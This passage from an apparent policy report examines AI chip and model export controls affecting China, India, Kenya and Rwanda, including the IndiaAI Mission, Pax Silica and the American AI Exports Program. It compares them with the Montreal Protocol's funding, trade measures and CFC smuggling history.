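Only the plan's registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Within a week, Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing plan as a proposal.

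ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, so the plan could speed up some releases. Alibaba, however, released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Ding and Anderson link this to the draft, but Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more from the model, because publishing weights makes it hard to charge for access.

China's leaders had given mixed signals for months. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and many observers concluded that releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next priority in the same speech was security and control, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the releases. An automatic licence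 places little burden on a developer today, but it gives officials a procedure they can later make stricter.

### What the United States could restrict

Since BIS deleted its control on closed weights, no dedicated US export control stops American developers from publishing their weights or foreigners from downloading them.

The US government could still discourage the use of Chinese models by ordering American websites to remove them or forbidding American companies to run them, but a user in Dhaka could then download the same files from a Chinese site. The Straits Times mentions possible US sanctions as a worry for Chinese developers. A sanctioned developer might lose customers and suppliers and so be able to publish less in future, but existing copies of its models would not be affected.

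### Whether limits on compute can delay releases

A state that cannot recall a released model can still try to prevent the next one by limiting access to compute. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and that the new US limits on rented compute could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to compute abroad. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and because GLM-5.5's delay began within days of the rule, it probably had other causes as well.

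Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these limits to affect mainly the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. Chan thinks these efforts will have an effect sooner, because developers use such outputs mostly to improve models they have already trained.

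Compute only loosely limits capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8×10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scored 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. OpenAI used perhaps eleven times as much compute for GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in compute.

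Under the Remote Access Rule's worldwide limit, a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. At 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips could complete the training run for Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months, not counting preliminary experiments. A run of 2×10^25 operations, the size of the largest Chinese runs so far, would take about two years. The limit is therefore a greater obstacle to keeping up with the frontier than to publishing another model of last year's quality, which is often good enough for a ministry or a small company.

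### Chinese chips as a substitute

Chinese chips matter to developing economies for two reasons. If Chinese developers can train on these chips, they will keep releasing open models whatever Washington does. Foreign buyers could also run the models on them. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough compute for training, and that it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other developers on Nvidia chips abroad. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen at first, and the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

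Harithas's figures from early 2025 imply that a buyer needed six to eight of Huawei's best chips to match the speed of one of Nvidia's newest. Huawei's chips may have improved since then, but they remain scarce, and Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia need them most urgently. A foreign buyer also takes a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. An operator with American customers or suppliers would have to take the warning seriously.

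Running a finished model is much easier than training one. The chips don't have to work together for months without a serious failure, and slower chips only mean longer waits or fewer users. A government that wants a few servers to run a downloaded model therefore needs much less from Huawei than Moonshot does, and Huawei may already be able to supply that government if it has any chips to spare.

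## India: access through subsidy and partnership

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, India had the same chip quota as the other middle-group countries. It was not among the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026. An Indian company can therefore apparently buy most advanced chips without a US licence still, unless it has a Chinese parent or plans to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms. The government subsidises computing time on such chips for Indian researchers and companies. It has also signed agreements with Washington that include promises of closer technology trade and a request for help in keeping the technology from China.

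### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme that pays for shared compute, public datasets and the development of Indian models. NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* puts the programme's total outlay at ₹10,372 crore (103.72 billion rupees), or about $1.2 billion at 86.4 rupees to the dollar, the rate used throughout.

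The IndiaAI Mission's original target was 10,000 graphics processors, according to Business Standard (2026). A minister told parliament in March 2026 that the total had reached 38,231 (New Kerala, 2026), and the government plans to add another 20,000, according to Elets eGov. Private operators such as Yotta and Sify supply the computing time after bidding on price, and the government subsidises what users pay. Start-ups, researchers and universities can apply. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 were with government bodies and 46 with start-ups and other small firms.

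The headline number combines chips of very different speeds. The tender included Nvidia's H100 and B200, which developers use to train large models, and the L4, which is about an eighth as fast as the H100. If the average chip in the pool were as fast as an H100, the pool would have used about three-quarters of India's old quota.

Officials usually quote a price of ₹65 an hour, which is close to the price of the weaker chips in the government's tender results from May 2025, as reproduced on the unofficial site veda.ng. The table adds two averages that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

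| Price for one chip for one hour | Rupees | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised subsidised rate | 65 | 0.75 |
| Average bid | 115.85 | 1.34 |
| H100, lowest bid, booked for a month | 134.10 | 1.55 |
| H100, lowest bid, on demand | 153 | 1.77 |
| B200, lowest bid, on demand | 323 | 3.74 |
| World market average, according to Vaishnaw | 216–259 | 2.50–3.00 |

The bids are prices before subsidy, so approved users may pay less. Even without a subsidy, a start-up adapting an open model on 64 H100s for 30 days would need 46,080 chip-hours and pay about $72,000, compared with $115,000 to $138,000 at Vaishnaw's world price. The saving is large for a small company but would hardly affect whether India could train a frontier model.

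Much of the pool seems to have been idle. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times obtained a letter in which the Mission told its suppliers that they had committed 33,099 chips and that it had assigned 12,638 of them to users. Users were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. Possible causes include slow approvals, a mismatch between the chips on offer and those developers wanted, and projects reserving chips months before they were ready to train. Whatever the cause, American limits on new chips were not holding the scheme back at the time.

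### Models built with public compute

More than 500 teams proposed models, and the government chose 12 in the first two rounds, according to PIB, its press office. The 12 include Sarvam AI, Soket AI, the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The best-known results are two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, that Sarvam trained with computing time from the Mission and presented at India's AI summit in February 2026. At one byte per parameter, the larger model fits on a single H200. Leading Chinese open models are about ten times as large or more.

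The Mission also runs AIKosh, a public library that held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February. Users had made about 26,000 downloads by the previous December, roughly three per item, which suggests that few of the models are widely used, at least through AIKosh.

This work has lasting benefits for India even if the models are modest. Indian developers hold the weights, so no foreign supplier can withdraw the models, and the engineers who trained them from scratch can use that experience to train more.

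### The much larger private industry

Private companies plan far more capacity than the Mission has. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the public pool needs at most about 54 megawatts, less than 2% of the 3,000 megawatts of planned Indian data centres that Harithas counted in early 2025. American companies have since added to those plans, with Google announcing a $15 billion AI hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025 and Microsoft promising $17.5 billion for India two months later. Together, the two commitments are about 27 times the Mission's budget. In an account of the February summit written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Torres describes further American commitments, from supplying chips to partnerships with Indian conglomerates.

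These sites will serve commercial customers, many of them abroad, and their owners will decide who gets the compute and at what price. A university that rents from an American cloud company in Hyderabad keeps its data in India, but it depends more on US government decisions than a university that uses the Mission's chips, because the suppliers already own those chips.

### What India signed

In early February 2026, India and the United States promised in a joint statement to increase trade in graphics processors and other data-centre equipment and to cooperate on export controls. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider repair of relations after disputes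 over tariffs and energy.

Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel had signed the founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. American officials were thinking of China's hold on rare earths, but an Indian critic could also apply the phrase to reliance on Nvidia's chips.

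On 15 November 2026, India and eight other partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that it commits them to strengthen safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology where this could give someone a military or intelligence advantage. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they also agreed to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry needs, and to set up working groups on AI adoption, innovation policy, supply chains and security.

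India gained a seat in the working groups and a reputation as a trusted partner, which may attract investors. None of the press accounts mentions a guaranteed supply of chips or models. India's obligations are also vague, but as a signatory it would find it awkward to ignore an American request to investigate a suspicious shipment.

Indian operators lose little business when India promises to keep American chips away from Chinese companies. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and its data-centre industry does not rely on Chinese tenants. In Malaysia, the same promise threatens some of the largest data-centre leases in Johor.

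### The summit declaration

India also hosted the AI Impact Summit in February. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, which describes affordable access to AI resources as important for development. The declaration also takes note of a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", a voluntary, non-binding framework for wider access to basic AI resources and for innovation suited to local needs.

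The declaration does not oblige any government to license a chip or keep a model online, which helps to explain why both the United States and China could endorse it. It did not stop the US Commerce Department from cutting off India's Mythos users four months later. Its main use to a developing country is that diplomats can quote it in later negotiations as an agreed statement that access matters.

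Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. He defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for a country's own people, and he advised governments to pursue strategic autonomy rather than full self-sufficiency (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Under this definition, a country can be sovereign while running American models on American chips, provided it controls its data and decides how to use the technology. After the June order, an Indian official might reasonably want the definition to include some assurance that the supplier will not withdraw access.

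### The American AI Exports Program

Kratsios was advertising the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 and officials now call the American SI Exports Program. It is meant to make American technology the default abroad before Chinese companies can do the same with theirs. The US Commerce Department selects consortia of companies, and its diplomats offer foreign buyers a menu of their products.

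The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to offer all five layers of the AI stack: chips and data-centre equipment, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. US content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. The owner of a closed model must be at least 51% American. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in China or another "country of concern", or have a majority owner from one.

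The call also excludes open-weight models by Chinese developers, such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It is unclear whether this covers models such as Sunflower, which a Ugandan developer built on Qwen. Other foreign open-weight models can be included if an American company installs, adapts and supports them. An American company could therefore include Sarvam's models in a package for Kenya. A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or closed models only in exceptional cases, as a "national champion", and only in its home country.

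Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, lead them (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). From 30 November, companies could apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

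Only companies apply to the programme, so no country has signed up to it. A foreign ministry or firm takes part by buying something, and its obligations come from the contract and any export licence. The buyer can keep using Qwen on its other servers unless the contract forbids this. Selected companies get help from US diplomats, priority in licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders, but the International Trade Administration guarantees neither a licence nor a loan.

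Buyers in India usually need no licence, so priority in licence reviews does not help them. It could matter a lot in Indonesia or Brazil. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that Washington announced the 33 consortia on the same day as the licence requirement for those countries. An Indonesian telecom company that wanted its own H100s would now have a reason to buy them through a selected consortium, even if another supplier were cheaper.

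Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the American AI Exports Program could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, takes that possibility seriously but also describes a harsher one, in which Washington makes access to restricted chips or models depend on buying American products for every other layer. The published rules contain no such condition, but they give officials wide discretion over which packages to promote and where.

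### Resources, access and income

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. A rich country or company can share the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled people. It can also give others access to finished systems, for example through cheap subscriptions or open weights, or share the income from AI through cash transfers, company shares or a global fund.

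The form of support affects what a poorer country can do afterwards. Shared chips or training let its own developers decide what to build. Access to a finished model helps more people sooner, but they have to take the model as it is. Money is the most flexible because a government could spend it on clinics or power lines if those were more urgent than AI.

| Scheme | Resources | Access to finished systems | Income |
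|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised compute and free datasets, for Indian users | Through the models it funds | None |
| Pax Silica | No reported commitment to supply any | No reported commitment | None |
| American AI Exports Program | For sale, possibly with American loans | For sale, possibly with American loans | None |

The IndiaAI Mission redistributes resources within India rather than sharing benefits internationally, because Indian taxpayers fund it and the users are Indian. Foreign chipmakers receive the full price of their chips. The American programme is mainly export promotion, but it could still speed up access, and so meet GovAI's definition of benefit sharing, if cheap loans or diplomatic help led to projects that would not otherwise have happened.

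Kratsios announced two smaller schemes in Delhi that come closer to sharing. Volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps will help public services in partner countries install AI applications, and the US Treasury is setting up a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. The White House did not say how large the fund would be. Neither scheme gives developing countries a share of AI companies' profits, or a regular payment for accepting limits like the one the ozone treaty's fund provides.

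### Whether compliance pays

Supporters of partnership argue that it makes controls easier to accept. Dennis and colleagues write that each state has a reason to ignore common rules that slow its own industry, but that making access to benefits depend on taking part can change that calculation. India seems to fit this argument. It has promised to help stop smuggling, its companies buy chips freely, and American firms are building there.

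Events in November 2026 show that signing the San Francisco Declaration is a poor guide to how BIS treats a country. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed on a Sunday, and the next day BIS announced that Singapore was on its list of five. Viet Nam did not sign and is not on the list, although C4ADS had traced suspicious shipments through both Viet Nam and India. BIS seems to have looked mainly at where large numbers of chips were going and who was using them, so India might have stayed off the list without signing anything.

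Opponents argue that political dependence has replaced the licence. They can point out that India is the only developing economy among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. India offers a market of 1.4 billion people, a large supply of engineers and a counterweight to China, while Qatar, another signatory, offers money. Eight days after the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce promised in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with security conditions that BIS will monitor. The department described the deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. Qatar's national AI company alone may buy 100,000 of the chips, more than twice as many as India's public scheme has for all of India.

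Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that plans around shared benefits may, if the stronger partner changes its mind and withdraws them, be more vulnerable than if it had never received them. They also warn against conditions such as a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud. India has so far avoided relying on a single partner by subsidising its own developers, buying American chips and letting its companies run Chinese open models.

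### Kenya and Rwanda

A comparison with Kenya and Rwanda shows how far India's approach depends on its size. The two African countries did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither is on the list of five or under a US arms embargo, so a Kenyan university can apparently buy H100s on the same legal terms as an Indian one. The opponents are wrong on this point, because a country does not need anything to trade to make ordinary purchases.

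A scheme like India's would also be feasible for smaller economies such as Kenya and Rwanda. India's public pool has one chip for about every 38,000 people. At the same ratio, Kenya would need about 1,500 chips and Rwanda about 380. At $34,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $51 million for Kenya and $13 million for Rwanda. Kenya's chips would need about 2 megawatts of power.

Money and customers are harder to find in Rwanda. India could seek competing bids because several private operators already had data centres and commercial clients, whereas Rwanda's government might receive one bid or none. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. If Indian developers used less than a quarter of the chips suppliers had committed, a Rwandan scheme could easily end up with expensive idle servers. Renting a few dozen chips from a cloud company might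 serve Rwanda better at first.

American packages may not suit such buyers either. IFP, a Washington think tank, warned that packages on the scale of a data centre would exclude many developing countries, which may need something smaller or may not have settled their priorities. The new single-deal route should help, because a health ministry could in principle buy one diagnostic application, hosted abroad, without the other four layers. The ministry would get a useful service quickly but no compute of its own.

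Kenya's one source of leverage is its choice of supplier. GPPi expects the American programme to focus on large, contested markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia. The International Trade Administration's call likewise favours markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Kenya can therefore ask for better terms while it remains uncommitted to either side, but it would lose some of that leverage if it accepted a contract excluding all Chinese products. Rwanda has a much smaller market. Its tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, might interest a group concerned with mineral supplies, but the Democratic Republic of Congo has far more minerals and still faces a US arms embargo.

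Kenya would have little leverage if BIS listed it. BIS listed Indonesia and Brazil even though they are also contested markets, and the Commerce Secretary could add Kenya if investigators found that traders were sending chips through Mombasa. Kenya's universities would then have to wait for licences, and its government would have no Pax Silica working group in which to object and no investment fund like Qatar's to speed up a decision.

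## The Montreal Protocol: limits that developing countries accepted

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and its loss leads to more skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage.

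The treaty is probably the strongest precedent for international limits that poorer countries accepted and, with some serious exceptions, kept. It has 198 parties, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*: every member of the United Nations and a few others. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances and that the ozone layer is on course to recover.

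### Later deadlines, trade bans and scientific reviews

The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Governments can therefore enforce the limits by regulating chemical plants and importers, without monitoring refrigerator owners. In 1987 industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

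Article 5 gave developing countries ten more years to comply if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. The original wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, also barred them from exceeding 0.3 kilograms during the delay. A country with few refrigerators could therefore join without giving up anything immediately, and its companies could wait for others to develop and test the substitutes. As members added new substances and stricter targets, they continued to give developing countries extra time.

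| Substances | Main deadline for industrial countries | Main deadline for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 2015 |
| HCFCs, weaker substitutes for CFCs | Phase-out by 2020, except for small servicing needs | Phase-out by 2030, with a similar exception |
| HFCs, which spare ozone but warm the climate | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045 for most, 85% by 2047 for the rest |

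Article 4 restricts trade with non-members. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes that members may not import controlled substances from states outside the treaty. Members later also banned exports of the substances to those states and imports from them of products containing the substances, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member without its own CFC plants would lose its supply, and one with plants would lose most of its customers. The treaty exempts non-members that can show they meet its limits, so a government could avoid the restrictions by complying without joining.

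Panels of scientists and technical experts review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, which binds all members without new ratification. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) contains one such decision, which members took "on the basis of the assessments". To add a new substance, members need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

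In 1995 the Montreal Protocol's members required developing countries to freeze HCFC consumption from 2016, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. In 2007, with better substitutes available, they moved the freeze forward to 2013. Governments could accept a modest first target because they knew they could revise it, but a developing country also had to worry that other members would tighten its limits after it joined.

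### India, China and the London amendments

India and China did not join in 1987. Rich countries had released nearly all the CFCs then in the atmosphere, while Indian and Chinese families were only beginning to buy refrigerators. Both countries made CFCs and had large home markets, so they had less to fear from trade restrictions than small importers did. They expected Western chemical companies to charge high prices for substitutes or the patents for them. The treaty encouraged aid but did not require anyone to pay for it.

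Developing countries had a strong bargaining position because their future consumption could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. Under the treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, India's roughly 800 million people and China's 1.1 billion could together have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year. World production of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s, according to *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a factsheet from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency. If the two countries had stayed out of the treaty, their consumption would have had no limit.

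Members addressed these objections in London in June 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, which NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* calls the first financial mechanism to come out of an international treaty. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined the protocol. Members also agreed to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes and related technology on "fair and most favourable conditions".

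The preamble changed accordingly. In the original text, reproduced by Turkey's environment ministry, members acknowledged that developing countries needed special provision "for these substances", meaning permission to keep using them for a while. The amended version in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) adds "the provision of additional financial resources".

Developing countries also gained power over decisions. They hold half the seats on the committee that runs the Fund. An adjustment that goes to a vote because members cannot agree needs a majority among developing countries as well as among the rest. A developing country that cannot meet its limits because the promised money or technology never arrived can notify the other members. They cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider what to do.

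In return, developing countries accepted stricter limits. The London meeting replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, by 2000 for industrial countries and 2010 for developing ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, though both had rejected the earlier version, which would have let them keep using CFCs.

### What the Fund pays for

The Fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs a company has because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $500,000 of new equipment and will spend $100,000 more a year on coolant. If the Fund agrees to cover two years of the extra coolant costs, the grant is $700,000. If the new process saves money, the Fund deducts the savings. The owner should end up roughly as well off as before, which removes most of its reason to lobby against the treaty.

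For large producers, the Fund switched to national agreements with payments in instalments. In 1999 it promised China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production over about a decade. Each instalment depended on evidence that production had fallen on schedule, so both governments had a continuing financial reason to comply.

By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. The Fund reports that these countries have phased out 510,094 ODP tonnes of consumption and production since 1991. An ODP tonne is the amount of a substance that does as much damage to ozone as one tonne of CFC-11.

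Dividing the approved money by those tonnes gives about $8,800 per ODP tonne, or less than $9 a kilogram. That slightly overstates the cost of protecting ozone, because some of the money went to HFC projects. Countries that use only small volumes of the chemicals received $350 million, about 9% of the funding that the Multilateral Fund breaks down by size of consumer. The Fund paid countries to avoid using these chemicals, so it had little to pay for in many of the poorest countries, which used few of them.

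Donors have become less generous. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's technical panel put the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, down from a record $965 million in the previous three-year budget, and $335 million of the new total was carried over from earlier years. Developing countries now have to cut HFCs while finishing the phase-out of HCFCs, so the shortfall could test whether they will keep to limits that donors only partly fund.

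### Smuggling in the 1990s

The staggered deadlines created a black market. Industrial countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996, but millions of their cars and refrigerators ran on them, and factories in Russia, China and India could still produce them cheaply. A heavy US tax raised the legal price there further. A widely quoted estimate from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year, and Miami customs officers ranked CFCs close to cocaine among the most valuable contraband.

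Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which dealers could still sell legally. An officer could not tell the two apart by looking at the cylinder. Other smugglers declared that a cargo was only passing through a port and then sold it locally.

Members responded to the smuggling in 1997 by requiring every country to license imports and exports of the controlled substances, which gave customs services records to compare. Donors also paid Russia to close its CFC plants, which it did by the end of 2000. The smuggling slowed the fall in consumption in rich countries but did not reverse it. Smuggling became less profitable as old equipment wore out and fewer places could lawfully make CFCs.

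### The return of CFC-11

All countries were supposed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, except for exempt uses. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that someone had probably resumed production.

Scientists can estimate world emissions of a gas from its concentration in the air. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, which has a lifetime of roughly 57.5 years. The air held about 5.8 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the 2000s, so sunlight destroyed around 100,000 tonnes a year. But between 2002 and 2012 the total fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions, mostly from old foam, must have replaced the other 50,000 tonnes or so. The researchers' more detailed model gives emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year.

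As the CFC-11 left in old foam ran out, the gas's concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster each year. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, polluted air from eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial chemicals.

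Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in the winds might account for up to half of this apparent increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as before, according to NOAA. The best remaining explanation was unreported new production.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with wind models, to locate the source. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They could not trace the rest because many regions had no suitable stations nearby.

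*Blowing it* (2018), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that the group's researchers posed as buyers and that 18 factories in ten Chinese provinces admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. Traders said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The group's *Illegal CFC-11 production* reports that Chinese authorities inspected 19 foam companies and found CFC-11 at only one, with six still under investigation, but also uncovered two illegal producers.

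By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the increase. The drop seems to have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, although the illegal foam may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that will leak out over decades. Publicity and Chinese inspections probably helped to end the production, but they may not be the only cause, because emissions of related chemicals suggest that production began to fall in 2017, before the findings appeared.

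The extra 13,000 tonnes were under 4% of peak production, so most of the phase-out held. But the treaty's reporting system missed the violation because it relies on government reports, and the producers had told nobody. Atmospheric measurements revealed it about five years after it began. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members have since adopted a decision to improve regional monitoring.

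Legal emissions may now be a bigger problem than illegal ones. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. A 2026 study projects that 3.6% will escape, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

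### Why countries joined

*Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, starts from the problem that every country benefits when others stop polluting, whether or not it stops too. A simplified version of his argument, with invented numbers, shows how hard this makes cooperation.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. If one cuts its pollution, it pays 3.5 and every country, including itself, gains 1. No country will act alone, since it would lose 2.5. If four countries act together, each gains 4 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of them wants to leave if the other three would then stop cutting their pollution. A fifth country would net only 1.5 if it joined, but gets 4 by staying out. The treaty therefore stays at four members, although all 100 countries would be far better off if everyone took part.

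Trade restrictions change this calculation. Suppose an outsider loses 0.1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. Joining still leaves a country 2.5 worse off on balance, but once there are more than 25 members, staying out leaves it even worse off, and every remaining country wants to join. With fewer members the threat is too weak, so enough countries have to join at the start. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

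For the threat of a trade ban to work, non-members must also believe that members will carry it out, even though a ban hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's ban was credible because members had their own reason to impose it. Without a ban, CFC production could have moved to non-members, and members would have paid for cuts that achieved little.

Barrett also points out that the richest countries had little reason to free-ride. A US government study from the late 1980s estimated that the limits would cost the United States $21 billion. The country would gain $1,363 billion even if it acted alone, mainly from fewer cancer deaths, and $3,575 billion under the treaty. Poorer countries had less to gain by such calculations and more urgent uses for their money. In Barrett's account, payments made it worth their while to join, and the trade measures discouraged anyone from staying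 outside.

Members introduced the funding and the trade ban at about the same time, so it is hard to establish which mattered more. India and China demanded money and joined soon after they got it, which suggests that funding mattered most for large countries with their own CFC plants. South Korea, which depended on exports of cars and electronics, had more reason to fear the trade ban and joined in 1992. Many small countries needed imported chemicals and also received grants, so their decisions fit either explanation.

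allAfrica reports that 176 of the 198 parties have ratified the later limits on HFCs, although the ban on trade in HFCs with non-parties does not start until 2033. The prospect of that ban may have influenced some governments, but most ratified well before it could hurt them, while the Fund was already paying for their plans.

Cheap substitutes probably made both tools workable. If replacing CFCs had cost a hundred times as much, donors would have been unlikely to pay, and members would have been tempted to cheat or leave. But the substitutes were not all ready in 1987. Companies developed many of them because the treaty guaranteed a market, so low costs were partly a result of the treaty's success. The illegal foam factories show that even a small price difference can tempt companies that nobody checks.

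A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which also helped. Governments could negotiate with them and inspect their plants, and a firm such as DuPont, the largest producer, could hope to profit from selling replacements. This explains why industrial countries agreed quickly better than it explains why more than a hundred countries without CFC plants joined. Money, later deadlines and access to supplies mattered more to those countries.

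### How the Kyoto Protocol differed

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had few of these features. It set emission targets for industrial countries but none, even delayed ones, for developing countries. Rich countries could pay for individual clean-energy projects in poorer countries, but the poorer countries still had no national limit. The treaty also did not restrict trade with non-members, so the United States could stay out without a penalty, and its industries could compete with those of members that had accepted limits.

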